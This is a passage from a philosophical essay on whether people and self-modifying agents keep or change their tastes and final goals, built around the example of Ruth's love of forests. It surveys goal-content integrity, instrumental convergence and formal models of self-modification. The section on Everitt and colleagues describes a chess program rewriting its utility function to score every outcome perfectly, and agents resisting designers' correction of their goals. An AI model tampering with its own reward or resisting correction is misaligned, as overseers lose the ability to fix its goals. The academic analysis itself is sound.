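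The exact condition is that the person wants the thing whether or not the want will last, so the object doesn't have to lie outside the self. Parfit wanted Venice saved, and he also wanted to be one of the people who saved it. The second desire is about himself, yet he would have wanted it fulfilled even if he later stopped caring. Similarly, Gandhi may want never to be a killer, apart from what he wants for his possible victims. Still, whether the object lies outside the self is a good guide, because desires about the outside world usually meet the condition and desires for enjoyment usually don't.

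Ruth could test herself by asking whether she would refuse the exchange of skills described above if she were guaranteed to enjoy the sea exactly as much as she now enjoys forests. Unlike Nozick's experience machine, the offer involves no deception, since she would be looking at a real coast and would know what she had done. She can also insist on the same kind of enjoyment. If she values the woods for a particular kind of calm, the sea must give her that calm and not just an equally intense thrill.

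If she accepts, her taste was probably enjoyment-based. If she refuses, we don't yet know why, so we can add to the offer that a trust will protect the valley as well as she would have, and for as long. If she now accepts, she first refused because she wanted to protect the trees. If she still refuses, she may want to remain a person who loves forests, or she may simply dislike having anyone edit her mind. Offering her a similar edit to something she doesn't care about, such as which side of the bed she prefers, would help to distinguish these last two motives.

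Most people would presumably swap coffee for tea on such terms, at least for a small payment. It is less obvious what they would say about the music they grew up with. The claim that *most* tastes are not final goals is therefore partly a prediction about how people would answer, and neither the joke nor the economic model can settle it.

### Plastic trees

Teaching and advertising might do to a whole population what a pill might do to Ruth. In *What's Wrong With Plastic Trees?*, a 1971 Berkeley working paper, Martin Krieger examined the reasons people give for preserving natural environments. *Science* published his argument in 1973. He held that people learn to want rare environments, much as they learn other wants, and that the public could deliberately steer this learning. People might then come to want places that are cheaper to supply. He guessed that there is "very little wrong" with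 plastic trees, and added in the paper's closing lines that such things could do much more to give most people the feeling of experiencing nature.

In 1972, Los Angeles County officials put up artificial trees on the central strip of a boulevard, where a new culvert had left only 11 to 18 inches of soil, too little for living trees. The artificial trees had factory-made leaves and branches wired to plumbing pipes. Unknown vandals tore some of them down, and the county stopped installing more. The vandalism is weak evidence of what the public thought of the trees.

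If people want forests only for the feeling, Krieger's proposal is the equal-enjoyment offer made to everyone at once, and their only reason to turn it down is doubt about whether it would work. But someone who wants the redwoods to go on standing will not be satisfied by feeling that they are, and she has good reason to resist lessons designed to make her stop wanting that. The fact that people learned to want wild places doesn't show which kind of want they have, just as Ruth's childhood doesn't show which kind she has.

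The legal scholar Laurence Tribe replied to Krieger in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974). He objected to policy analysis that treats satisfying human wants as the only purpose of protecting nature. People who feel that they owe something to a forest have to defend it as a source of recreation or scenery to get a hearing. Tribe feared that if they did this often enough, they would lose the sense of obligation that had first moved them.

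His worry also applies to the equal-enjoyment test. If Ruth's friends keep asking how many units of pleasure she gets from the valley, she might start to think of it that way, and the test would then change the answer it was supposed to reveal. Tribe's reply shows that some people's concern for nature isn't conditional, though this doesn't refute the view that most tastes are. It also shows that we shouldn't describe all concern for nature as a demand for pleasant experiences merely because that makes it easier to count.

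### Why anyone would want better taste

If a taste is only a way of getting enjoyment, it may seem odd that people work so hard to improve theirs. Jerrold Levinson raised this problem in *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2002). Hume had proposed that the shared verdict of good critics sets the standard in art. Levinson asked why someone who isn't a good critic, and is perfectly happy with what she already enjoys, should care about that verdict or work at learning to like what the critics like.

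His answer relies on works that people have kept finding rewarding across many generations and cultures. A good critic is someone who can appreciate these masterpieces, which makes her a reliable guide to which other works can offer experiences of that quality. The contented listener therefore has evidence that she could have more rewarding experiences if she trained her taste.

This fits the view that tastes are means. The listener exchanges a less productive skill for a more productive one, as Stigler and Becker's concert-goer does, and her interest in rewarding experience stays the same. Goal-content integrity gives her no reason to hesitate, and she doesn't have to think her present taste is false or shameful.

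But a mind that can edit itself would have an easier way to get more enjoyment. Instead of spending years learning to hear what is going on in a late Beethoven quartet, Ruth could adjust herself to enjoy advertising jingles just as intensely. If the masterpieces are better only because people enjoy them more, she would have no reason to prefer the quartet. If she still prefers it, she must think the quartet deserves her enjoyment in a way the jingle doesn't, or that there is something in it worth understanding. In that case she wants more from music than enjoyment, and a promise of equal enjoyment would not be enough to make her give up her taste for the quartet.

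## The view that some agents want their tastes to change

Someone who struggles with a late string quartet because she hopes to love it one day wants her own taste to change. Bostrom allows for such cases, saying that an agent may deliberately change its final goals if one of them is about what its goals should be. For example, an agent that isn't yet compassionate might want to become the type that acts from compassion, and that goal gives it a reason to change.

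Bostrom also considers people who decide to have a child. They may not particularly value the future child, or even like children, yet predict that they will come to love this one for its own sake. He suggests that they may have a final goal of becoming people who care about someone else for that person's own sake. Or they may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which require this change in their goals.

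Both explanations can apply to changes in taste. A man who takes a job in Vienna may expect to end up liking opera, and accept this as part of living there. His sister may buy a season ticket because she wants to be someone who loves opera. Only she has a preference about her own preferences, so only she would be dissatisfied if they got everything else they wanted but their tastes stayed the same.

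An agent can want its tastes to change only up to a certain point. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything from films to conversation and sees no value in whimsy. Giang would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he expects to become more like her if they spend more time together. Once his tastes match Gail's, the same wish gives him a reason to keep them as they are.

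Ruth might have a more open-ended wish, to go on finding new things to love. Suppose she gives one point to each decade in which experience brings her to love something new, and no points for loving forests. A century in which her love moves from forests to the sea, then to deserts, and so on, with a new love each decade, scores 10, while a century of loving only forests scores 0. Because the score depends on her own tastes, her best plan can include losing her love of forests. But she would probably find fewer new loves if she stopped wanting them, so goal-content integrity gives her a reason to protect that wish, though not her love of forests.

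Openness isn't always a final goal, however. Someone who samples new music to find out what she enjoys most is using openness as a means, and would no longer need it if she knew exactly what she would enjoy.

### The student who doesn't love music yet

The philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about how people work towards valuing something they don't yet fully grasp. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains her main example with two students in a music class, whom he calls Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and doesn't care whether he learns to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but would reject any way of getting one that didn't also help her appreciate music for its own sake. She can't say to her own satisfaction what she expects to gain. Unlike a music lover, she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

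Callard (2016) argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that we can't analyse learning to value something new as satisfying values we already have. Callard therefore introduces "proleptic", or anticipatory, reasons. Jane's reason for listening partly reflects what appeals to her now, such as the grade, and partly the person she is trying to become. This would be a more serious challenge to the argument about Ruth than Bostrom's exception. According to step 3, Ruth decides by the goals she has now, whereas Jane, on Callard's account, is guided partly by a value she has yet to acquire.

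Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he kept running, it became easier and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. At every stage, the reasons he already had were enough to make the next run sensible. He also doesn't find Jane's vagueness about her goal unusual, since people often act intentionally without fully understanding their motives. She can say that people she respects value music and that she wants to understand why.

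Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard's student hardly seems to want music. When Wolfson first encountered free improvisation, he was baffled, put off and intrigued at once. A listener in that state already has a partial grasp of what the music offers, and wanting to hear more is an ordinary reason to take a class.

These objections seem right about most people who try to improve their taste. If so, Jane's present curiosity is enough to explain what she does, and step 3 still holds. Callard's account is more useful for a student who has almost no interest in music and still pursues it for its own sake, but it is hard to tell whether such a student is responding to a special kind of reason or is just stubborn.

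Suppose someone offers Jane a pill that will make her adore symphonies by tomorrow. Wolfson thinks a learner is normally interested in the music rather than in improving herself. If that is true of Jane, the pill might not give her what she wanted, because she could love symphonies without understanding them and then stop trying to understand them.

### Becoming someone you can't imagine

Jane can listen to a symphony before she commits, but L. A. Paul (2014) imagines a choice with no such preview in "Becoming a Vampire", the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*. All your friends have become vampires and love it. They drink only animal blood, so they kill no humans, but they can't explain to a human what their lives are like. You have one chance to join them. You can't compare the two lives by imagining each, and your friends' enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence because they now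 have the preferences of vampires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* describes transformative experiences as changing people in two ways. They teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and they alter core preferences or goals. Tasting durian, a fruit that some people adore and others find repulsive, usually does only the first. L. A. Paul argues that having a first child can do both. She advises people to make such choices according to whether they want to discover who they'll become.

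The argument for keeping a taste depends on Ruth being able to predict the results of an edit. If an edit would give her a new sense and a taste for sounds that no human has ever heard, she can't work out how much she would enjoy them. But if she wants her valley to survive, she mainly needs to know whether her later self would sell it. She can learn something about that from how other people behaved after the same edit, even if she can't imagine their experiences. Paul's problem therefore makes it much harder to judge edits to enjoyment-based tastes than edits to world-directed ones.

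Paul's advice gives someone who values discovery a reason to accept the vampire's bite without first predicting that she will enjoy the result. That reason isn't enough on its own, because it would apply equally to a mysterious change that turned out to be dreadful. Paul accepts that science and other people's advice can supply some relevant information. Many real changes also allow more rehearsal than the vampire's bite does. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason points out that people who become parents watch children, imagine family life and try to learn about it before they decide.

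Even if Ruth knew exactly what she would become, she might wonder whose values should guide her choice. When Pettigrew was considering whether to adopt a child, he thought he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. He proposes taking a weighted average of what those selves want.

In a simplified version, suppose that present Ruth scores a life devoted to the woods at 10 and a life devoted to the sea at 4. If she keeps her love, her future self will still score the woods at 10. If she changes it, her future self will score the sea at 12. Let w be the weight she gives to her future self, with the rest going to her present self. Keeping her love scores 10 whatever w is. Changing it scores

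4(1 − w) + 12w = 4 + 8w,

which is more than 10 only if w is above three quarters. If she gives all the weight to her present self, we are back with the original argument. Giving some of it to the child who first loved forests would make change harder to justify.

This calculation treats a point on one self's scale as equal to a point on another's, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can make such comparisons. The problem is worse for a mind that can edit itself. Suppose Ruth, who now scores a car park at 4, could make herself so ecstatic about it that her future self would score it at 100. A future weight of just over one sixteenth would then justify the edit. To avoid this, she has to limit how much a self can gain by being enthusiastic, or give less weight to selves that come about in the wrong way.

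### Finding out what one wanted

Some apparent changes of taste may be discoveries about what one wanted all along. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, makes a related point about machines. Suppose a company builds an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. That goal doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so Petersen expects that the machine would have to learn its final goal.

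Petersen proposes that a machine could correct its own goal through reasoning that aims at coherence. It would try to fit together its vague aims, the possible ways of making them precise and its beliefs about the world, without treating any of them as fixed. This is meant to answer the objection that if the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard was its real goal, and if it has no standard, the correction is arbitrary. He thinks people reason in a similar way. When Scrooge comes to value cheer over money, we could say that he had wanted happiness all along, but that goal is too vague to have told him what to do.

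Ruth's goal is vague too. She may never have asked whether a plantation in straight rows or a simulated wood counts as a forest. Suppose she decides after years of thought that what she loved was wildness, and that a salt marsh has more of it than a plantation. On Petersen's view, there may be no sharp line between changing her goal and working out what it was. Goal-content integrity would then allow more change than it first seems to, because some of her goal's content doesn't exist until she has worked it out. It would still rule out many changes, such as a switch to car parks, which she couldn't plausibly say she had wanted all along.

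Petersen then argues that coherence might make a superintelligence ethical. Software can copy itself so easily that there may be no real difference between its future self and a descendant with the same goal. The machine will want its successors to share its purposes, and it will notice that it is a successor of the people who built it. It should therefore take its builders' purposes into account, so a machine built to make paperclips would make ones people can use instead of turning everyone into paperclips. The same reasoning should lead it to consider the goals of other humans. Petersen gives the whole argument about a 30 per cent chance of being right, and it doesn't cover machines whose goals are simple enough to specify in full.

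The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from the agent back to its builders, which he describes as his own addition. Goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to make its successors serve its goals, but not a reason to serve the goals of its predecessors. Ruth can treat her childhood love of woods as evidence of what she wants now, but she doesn't have to follow it.

### Growth and corruption

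Suppose someone offers the open-ended Ruth a pill that will fix her tastes for good. She would keep loving forests but never come to love anything new. By the scoring above, each later decade would score zero, so she should refuse. The original argument applies to her after all, but it gives her reason to preserve her openness to new tastes rather than her love of forests.

Ruth might accept the loss of her openness if she wants to keep changing only for as long as she feels like it. Her openness would then be conditional on its own persistence, like the desires Parfit described. She might also accept if she is open to everything, including that loss, but then she would have no objection to the car-park edit either. If she wants to grow, she needs some way of telling which changes count as growth.

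She can't simply ask whether she would be glad afterwards. Pettigrew discusses a similar test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. A nudge can lead to an experience that changes someone's values, and she may then approve of the nudge only because her values changed. Asking whether she would regret the choice is no more reliable. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. She knows that writing it would raise her standards beyond what the novel could meet, so she would regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, she'll keep her present standards and regret that she didn't. Most readers would probably call her higher standards an improvement, even though they would spoil her pleasure in her own book.

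Experience can change people for bad reasons, even if it seems more promising to look at how a change comes about and to trust experience and reflection more than direct editing. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who is choosing between police work and a conservation job. She expects that police training would make her value conformity more, whether or not she discovered anything good about it, because people tend to take on values that suit their work. A direct edit can also be thoughtful. Giang, for example, might use one to complete the change after ten years of trying to enjoy frivolity. Speed doesn't separate the two kinds of change either, since Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that values can shift gradually or abruptly, and from outside pressure or from within.

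The route to a new taste may matter mainly for whether it responds to the thing the person comes to love. Jane's lessons might bring her to love a symphony because they help her hear what is in it. If she gave an advertising jingle the same attention, she would probably soon get bored. A pill could make her love the jingle, or the hum of a refrigerator, just as easily as the symphony. Before a change, Ruth can therefore ask whether the process would make her love the object whatever it was like, and she can ask this without relying on the values she will have afterwards. If it would, her later love will be no evidence that the object was worth loving.

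This test works only roughly. People become fond of songs partly because they hear them often, so even ordinary listening isn't purely a response to the music. The test also assumes that some objects are more worth loving than others, which someone might accept for quartets but not for ice cream. Callard answers that aspiration aims at real value, so nobody can aspire to be a gangster. That may be the right way to use the word "aspire", but it doesn't help a person who can't yet tell whether what attracts her is valuable.

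### A million dollars a pill

A person can also lose a taste through changes that each seem too small to matter. Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, gives a new version of the Gandhi murder pill. Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to become a murderer. But suppose he is offered a million dollars for each pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. After one pill he would still be a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives.

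After careful thought, he decides to take five pills and stop at 95 per cent, the lowest level at which he is sure he would keep to his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95 per cent, and he cares a little less about pacifism. If every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous, this one will aim for 90, the next for 85, and so on until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

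A fading taste can work in the same way. Ruth again has 100 units to divide, and her original values score a division as 3√a + √f, where f is the amount spent on forests and a is the amount spent on everything else. As her love of forests fades, the second term becomes s√f, with s falling from 1 to 0. At each stage she chooses the best division by her current values. The last column shows how that division scores by her original values.

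| Strength of her love | Units she spends on forests | Score by her original values |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 31.62 |
| 95% | 9.1 | 31.62 |
| 70% | 5.2 | 31.49 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 31.24 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 30.32 |
| 0% | 0.0 | 30.00 |

Suppose Ruth's love fades in twenty steps of 5 per cent. By the values she holds when she takes each step, she loses only about 0.004 points, and the twenty losses add up to about 0.08. By her original values, she loses 1.62 points over the whole change, about twenty times as much. The totals differ because she judges each later step with a love that has already weakened.

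If a company offers Ruth a benefit worth 0.05 points for each step, every version of her that looks only at the next step will accept. By the end she has received 1 point in benefits but is still 0.62 points worse off by her original values. If the original Ruth could control all the later decisions, she would take six steps and stop at 70 per cent, for a gain of about 0.16 points. If she couldn't control them but foresaw where the offers would lead, she should turn down the first.

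Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", a possibly arbitrary line that a person commits in advance to defend. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth.

Exactly where the fence stands may not matter much. In Ruth's example, stopping anywhere between five and eight steps gives her nearly the same gain, so she can choose a line that is easy to recognise. Alexander compares the problem to playing a computer game late at night. Midnight makes a good limit because it is a round number, and a player who continues until 12:01 will find a new limit of 12:10 harder to defend.

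The limit is harder to enforce, because the Gandhi at 95 per cent would rather move it to 90. The threat to his possessions works only if he still values them, which he presumably does, because the pills affect only his reluctance to kill. Ruth likewise needs a penalty she will still care about after her tastes change. Threatening to sell the valley would work less well as she lost interest in it, so she would do better to risk money she had saved for concerts. She should also have someone else enforce the penalty, because if she can edit her tastes, she may also be able to edit her promises.

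Many tastes fade without pills. *Expanding transformative experience* (Carel and Kidd, 2019) argues that transformative experiences can build up gradually over long periods. If Ruth's taste faded this way, there may be no clear point, like the sixth pill, at which she could refuse further change. She could track her spending on forests, but a fall from 10 units to 9.1 might only mean that she had a busy year. By the time her spending had halved, she would be close to 70 per cent and might not want anyone to restore what she had lost.

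A fixed limit on how far a taste may move also suits only someone who wants to keep that taste. If Jane had sworn never to let her musical taste shift by more than 5 per cent, she could hardly have learned to love symphonies. The open-ended Ruth would do better to limit how her tastes change. She might refuse to sell them and wait a year before any edit. Small exceptions could weaken that rule too, if she cut the year to eleven months and then to ten. Alexander's fence is therefore useful to her, but she should use it to protect the waiting period and let her love of forests change.

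## Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Suppose Ruth waits out her year and then decides to let her love of forests lapse. By the original argument she has made a mistake, because when she decided, she still wanted the valley to survive and could foresee that it would suffer. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that she need not have been irrational, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so never fails to take the means to a goal it has.

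The other views disagree about which tastes are final goals and what those goals contain, but they all accept that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals. Southan and colleagues question whether rationality requires that protection. If it doesn't, Gandhi could be rational without protecting his pacifism, just as Ruth could be without protecting her taste in landscape.

### Marian and the blue wall

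They challenge one part of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same means, such as survival, resources and the preservation of their goals. Bostrom combines this thesis with the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for reasons. Gandhi could refuse the murder pill on grounds of ends-rationality, because he thinks killing is wrong and doesn't want to become someone who does it. But a machine that counts grains of sand may have no reason for counting them, and Bostrom means his thesis to cover that machine too. Defenders of the thesis therefore have to show that means-rationality alone requires the machine to keep its goal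 of counting.

In a slightly simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she can press a button that preserves her goal. She knows that if she doesn't press it, she will wake up without the goal and leave the wall half painted. Marian paints all day, doesn't press the button, and goes to bed.

On the first day, she wants the wall blue and works on it. On the second day, she does no painting, but she no longer wants it blue. She never neglects the painting while she has the goal.

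One version of the means-rationality requirement allows what Marian does. Way defends it in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*. It says that a person must either intend the necessary means to her end or not intend the end. A man who plans to learn Portuguese, and believes that he must study every evening to do it, can meet this requirement by studying or by giving up the plan. Once he gives it up, he no longer makes a mistake when he spends an evening watching television instead. Marian meets the requirement by intending the means one day and by giving up the end the next.

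### When she declines to press

The obvious reply is that Marian was irrational on the first day, when she declined to press the button even though she still wanted the wall blue and knew it would not be blue unless she pressed. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection.

They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will later lack the means to one's goal. If Marian had thrown her brushes into a river, she would have woken up wanting a blue wall and unable to paint one. But they make an exception when the means one will lack is the goal itself. If Marian loses the goal, she will no longer want the wall finished when she leaves it unfinished, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

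Critics answer that someone is means-irrational if she doesn't take a means she knows to be necessary for an end while having that end, whether or not she achieves it. A storm can stop a careful painter from finishing a wall, while a neighbour may finish it for a careless one. Marian fails to take such a means on the first day, so she is irrational then, whatever she wants on the second.

The critics seem to be right about Marian, if on the first day she wants the wall to be blue by the end of the second. That desire is about the wall, which will be just as unfinished if she stops caring. The exception is more plausible for another of the paper's examples. Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons it on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. By her earlier goal, that is a failure, but nothing seems to have gone wrong. Most people who want cake want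 it only while they still feel like eating it, as with the conditional desires that Parfit described. The timing problem is therefore convincing for desires of that kind, which goal-content integrity never protected, but much less so for a wish that a wall be blue or that a valley survive.

The disagreement is partly about what it takes to have a goal. Some critics think that a goal must work like a desire, leading the agent to do whatever it expects will satisfy that desire. An employee who says that finishing a report is his goal, but has no desire to finish it, hardly has that goal. If goals work like this, Marian's goal should lead her to press the button. Southan prefers a broader definition, on which a final goal is anything an agent pursues for its own sake, because a superintelligence might not care about its goals in the way people do. On that definition, a goal might guide an agent's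 painting each day without making the agent care whether it will have the goal tomorrow.

Such an agent is possible but would be strange. If pressing has no downside and Marian still doesn't press, we might suspect that she had already stopped wanting the wall blue. If so, the critics have no complaint about her choice, but the example no longer shows someone rationally giving up a goal she still has.

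The exception also has an odd consequence for anyone with several goals. Ruth could drop the forests and spend everything on her other aims, or drop the other aims and spend everything on forests. Either way she takes better means to her remaining goals, so by the exception she has done nothing irrational. An agent that dropped all its goals couldn't violate the requirement at all. Southan and colleagues could accept this, since they claim only that means-rationality doesn't forbid such changes. But a requirement that is so easy to meet is little help in predicting what an agent will do.

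The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what someone could coherently intend from what she has reason to intend. Bostrom's argument was about reasons, and Marian could have a reason to keep her goal even if ignoring it leaves her attitudes coherent.

Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually instrumentally rational. He denies only that abandoning the goal would be instrumentally irrational. Southan and colleagues don't predict that agents will drop their goals, and Southan allows that a superintelligence might keep its goals for other reasons, such as its makers having built it to care about its goals the way people care about theirs.

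One of those other reasons could apply to Ruth. The argument is about a hypothetical superintelligence with no well-being. If loving forests makes Ruth's life better, giving up that love could be a mistake about her own good, even if it breaks no rule about means and ends.

### Desires drawn at random

Whether agents are likely to keep their goals is a separate question, which the philosopher Gallow addresses using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes that we know nothing about what she wants, so he treats her desires as randomly drawn from all possible desires. He then asks whether instrumental rationality makes some of her choices more likely than others. He finds a general bias towards keeping her desires, but none towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

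In his example, Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, but first she can change her desires so that she will prefer *a*. She is equally likely to prefer either option now. If she cares only about which one she gets, she has no reason to make the change in either case. If she already prefers *a*, the change makes no difference. If she prefers *b*, it would lead her to pick what she now regards as the worse option, which gives her a reason not to make it.

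Sia might also care what her desires are, as Ruth would if loving forests were part of her self-image. She would then treat getting *a* with her old desires and getting *a* with new ones as different outcomes. Keeping her desires lets her choose the better of *a* and *b*, while changing them gets her only *a* with new desires. She will therefore change only if that outcome beats both others. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If the values she assigns to the three outcomes come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is two thirds. If she had ten options after keeping her desires and still only one after changing them, it would be ten elevenths.

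Sia tends to keep her desires, whether or not she is fond of them, because her present desires will then determine a later choice. The same mechanism biases her towards choices that leave her more choices later.

Gallow warns that the bias need not appear in every decision, though he expects it in many. In one of his counterexamples, Sia's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it changes her goal to pressing the right button as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes her goal back. If she gets six presses and follows her current goal each time, she will press left three times. To preserve her present goal, she would have to press right every time and would never press left, so she achieves that goal better by letting it change.

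The percentages don't carry over to Ruth, because her desires come from a human life and not from a random draw. They also don't resolve the timing problem. Gallow's result shows what tends to happen if Sia scores every outcome by the desires she has now, including outcomes in which she has lost them. Marian's defenders would say that means-rationality doesn't require her to score outcomes that way.

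### Three ways to judge an edit

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compare agents that judge changes to themselves in different ways. At each step in their model, an agent acts in the world and chooses the utility function it will act on at the next step, which may be its current one. They assume that the agent can make any such change at any time, so inability can't explain why an agent keeps its goals.

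Let h_k be everything that the agent has done in the world and observed up to step k, leaving out its edits to itself. A utility function u gives each such history a score between 0 and 1. Scores at later steps count for less, because the agent multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step it has to wait. An agent deciding at step t has the function u_t, and u_(k+1) is the function it will have just after step k. The three agents rate an action as follows, adding up over every step k from t onwards:

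Hedonistic: E_ig[Σ γ^(k−t) u_(k+1)(h_k)]

Ignorant: E_ig[Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k)]

Realistic: E_re[Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k)]

E_ig and E_re are both expected values, but they rest on different predictions. With E_ig, the agent predicts that it will keep following its present plan whatever edits it makes, while with E_re it predicts that after an edit it will do what the edited agent would do. The hedonistic agent judges each part of the future by the values it will have at that time. The ignorant and realistic agents both judge by their present values, but only the realistic agent foresees that an edit will change its behaviour.

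Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent's best possible policy is to adopt a utility function that gives the top score to everything. Each step then scores 1, and the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can exceed. If γ is 0.9, the total is 10. In their example, a chess-playing program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it change its own utility function. It sets the function to return 1 whatever happens, so its chess moves no longer affect its score. In the worst case, the agent would care only about surviving to keep collecting perfect scores. The theorem holds even for a version of this agent that correctly foresees how it will behave after the edit.

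The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two plans involve the same actions in the world and differ only in an edit to the agent, it values them equally, because it doesn't expect the edit to affect anything it does later. It may therefore leave itself alone or seriously damage itself. Everitt and colleagues think designers will typically get this kind of agent if they build it on the assumption that its actions can never affect the agent itself.

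Omohundro's prediction comes true only for the realistic agent. If it chooses its first policy optimally, every later policy that it adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by its first utility function:

Q(h, π_t(h)) = Q(h, π_1(h)).

Here Q is the realistic rating by the first function, h is any history the agent actually reaches, and π_1(h) and π_t(h) are the actions that its first and later policies choose there. A realistic chess program that found the same bug would leave its function unchanged, because it would predict that a version of itself that counted any result as good would play worse chess.

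The theorem protects the agent's behavior, and its goal only as far as the goal affects that behavior. A realistic agent can adopt a policy that would make it act badly in situations it will never meet, and it can delete a taste that makes no difference to its actions.

The theorem also assumes that utility functions don't score the edits themselves, and that what the agent observes doesn't depend on the edits. The first excludes a Ruth who wants to be someone who loves forests, and the second excludes a partner who can read her mind. Everitt and colleagues add that realistic agents have drawbacks. They resist designers who want to correct a mistaken goal, and they want to stop learning if learning changes their utility function. A realistic Ruth whose values shifted with every concert would want to stop them from shifting, unless the concerts were only teaching her about something that didn't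 change, such as what she enjoys.

Hibbard had shown earlier, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), that under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to do so. Everitt and colleagues point out that his proof establishes only that one of the best policies leaves the agent unmodified, which is true even of an ignorant agent. Hibbard's agent leaves itself unmodified when there is a tie, because it modifies itself only if it would gain by doing so. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Similarly, in the dispute about Marian, showing that it is rational for her to keep her goal doesn't show that it would be irrational for her to drop it.

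Neither result alone prevents an agent from deceiving itself about the world. The chess program might leave its goal intact but tamper with the program that reports who has won. Ruth might keep her love of forests but show herself convincing footage of a valley that no longer exists. Hibbard suggests an agent should compute its utility from a model of the world that it infers from its observations, rather than from the observations alone. For example, he can't see his dogs as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges how happy they are from that belief. If Ruth cares about her valley in the same way, false footage would only damage the model she relies on to protect it.

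### A taste for cheap patterns

The forest example shows how the three agents come apart. With her love intact, Ruth gives forests 10 of her 100 units and scores about 31.6. Now a company offers to replace her love of forests with a love of cheap patterns, which she could look at whenever she liked. Her new values would be

V = 3√a + 10,

where a is again what she spends on her other aims and the 10 comes from the patterns, at no cost. After the edit she would spend all 100 units on her other aims and score 30 + 10 = 40 by her new values. By her present ones, which count patterns for nothing, she would score 30.

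| How Ruth judges | What she expects to spend on forests after the edit | Score with the edit | Score without it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0 | 40 | 31.6 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 10 | 31.6 | 31.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0 | 30 | 31.6 | Refuses |

The hedonistic Ruth would accept even if she expected to keep giving forests their 10 units, since she would still score about 38.5. But if the same company could make her adore everything equally, she would choose that over patterns.

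If the ignorant Ruth accepts, it will be because she sees nothing at stake. She expects to keep paying for the valley but then finds that she doesn't want to. She ends up at 30 by her original values, a loss of 1.6 points that her calculation didn't include.

The realistic Ruth objects only to losing her old taste. If the company offered to add the love of patterns and leave her love of forests alone, she would still divide her money 90 to 10 and score 31.6 by her present values, so she would be indifferent to the offer. The hedonistic Ruth would be eager to accept because she would score 41.6.

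The timing problem fits the hedonistic agent only imperfectly. The hedonistic Ruth drops her goal because she gains by it, whereas Marian gains nothing, and the claim about her is only that she leaves no goal of hers unmet. A closer match would be an agent that judges by its present goals but treats failure at a goal as irrelevant in any future where it has lost that goal. Such an agent would have no reason to object to the edit for the valley's sake, and its goal would be conditional in the sense already described.

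The theorems also do not prove that realistic judgement is the rational kind. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function, and they admit that realistic agents do well by that measure is "nearly tautological". The hedonistic agent does best by its own formula, and it would protect that formula. If someone offered to make the hedonistic Ruth realistic before the company called, she would foresee herself turning down the patterns and staying at 31.6 instead of 40, so she would refuse. Her way of judging therefore survives much as Omohundro expected goals to survive, although the goals she judges by can change at any time.

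### Finding out which kind a mind is

We could read a simple program's code to find out which utility function it uses to score a future in which it has changed, and whether it predicts its later actions from the edited function or the old one. An uploaded brain wouldn't contain a line of code that specifies either, so we would have to rely on what Ruth does when someone makes her an offer.

To find out whether she is ignorant, we could show her an accurate forecast of what she would spend on forests after the edit and see whether it changes her decision. Believing the forecast isn't enough, because, as Everitt and colleagues note, an agent could fully understand the effects of self-modification and still choose by the ignorant formula. If she was about to accept the patterns and now refuses because the valley would lose its 10 units, she is judging realistically, at least about this.

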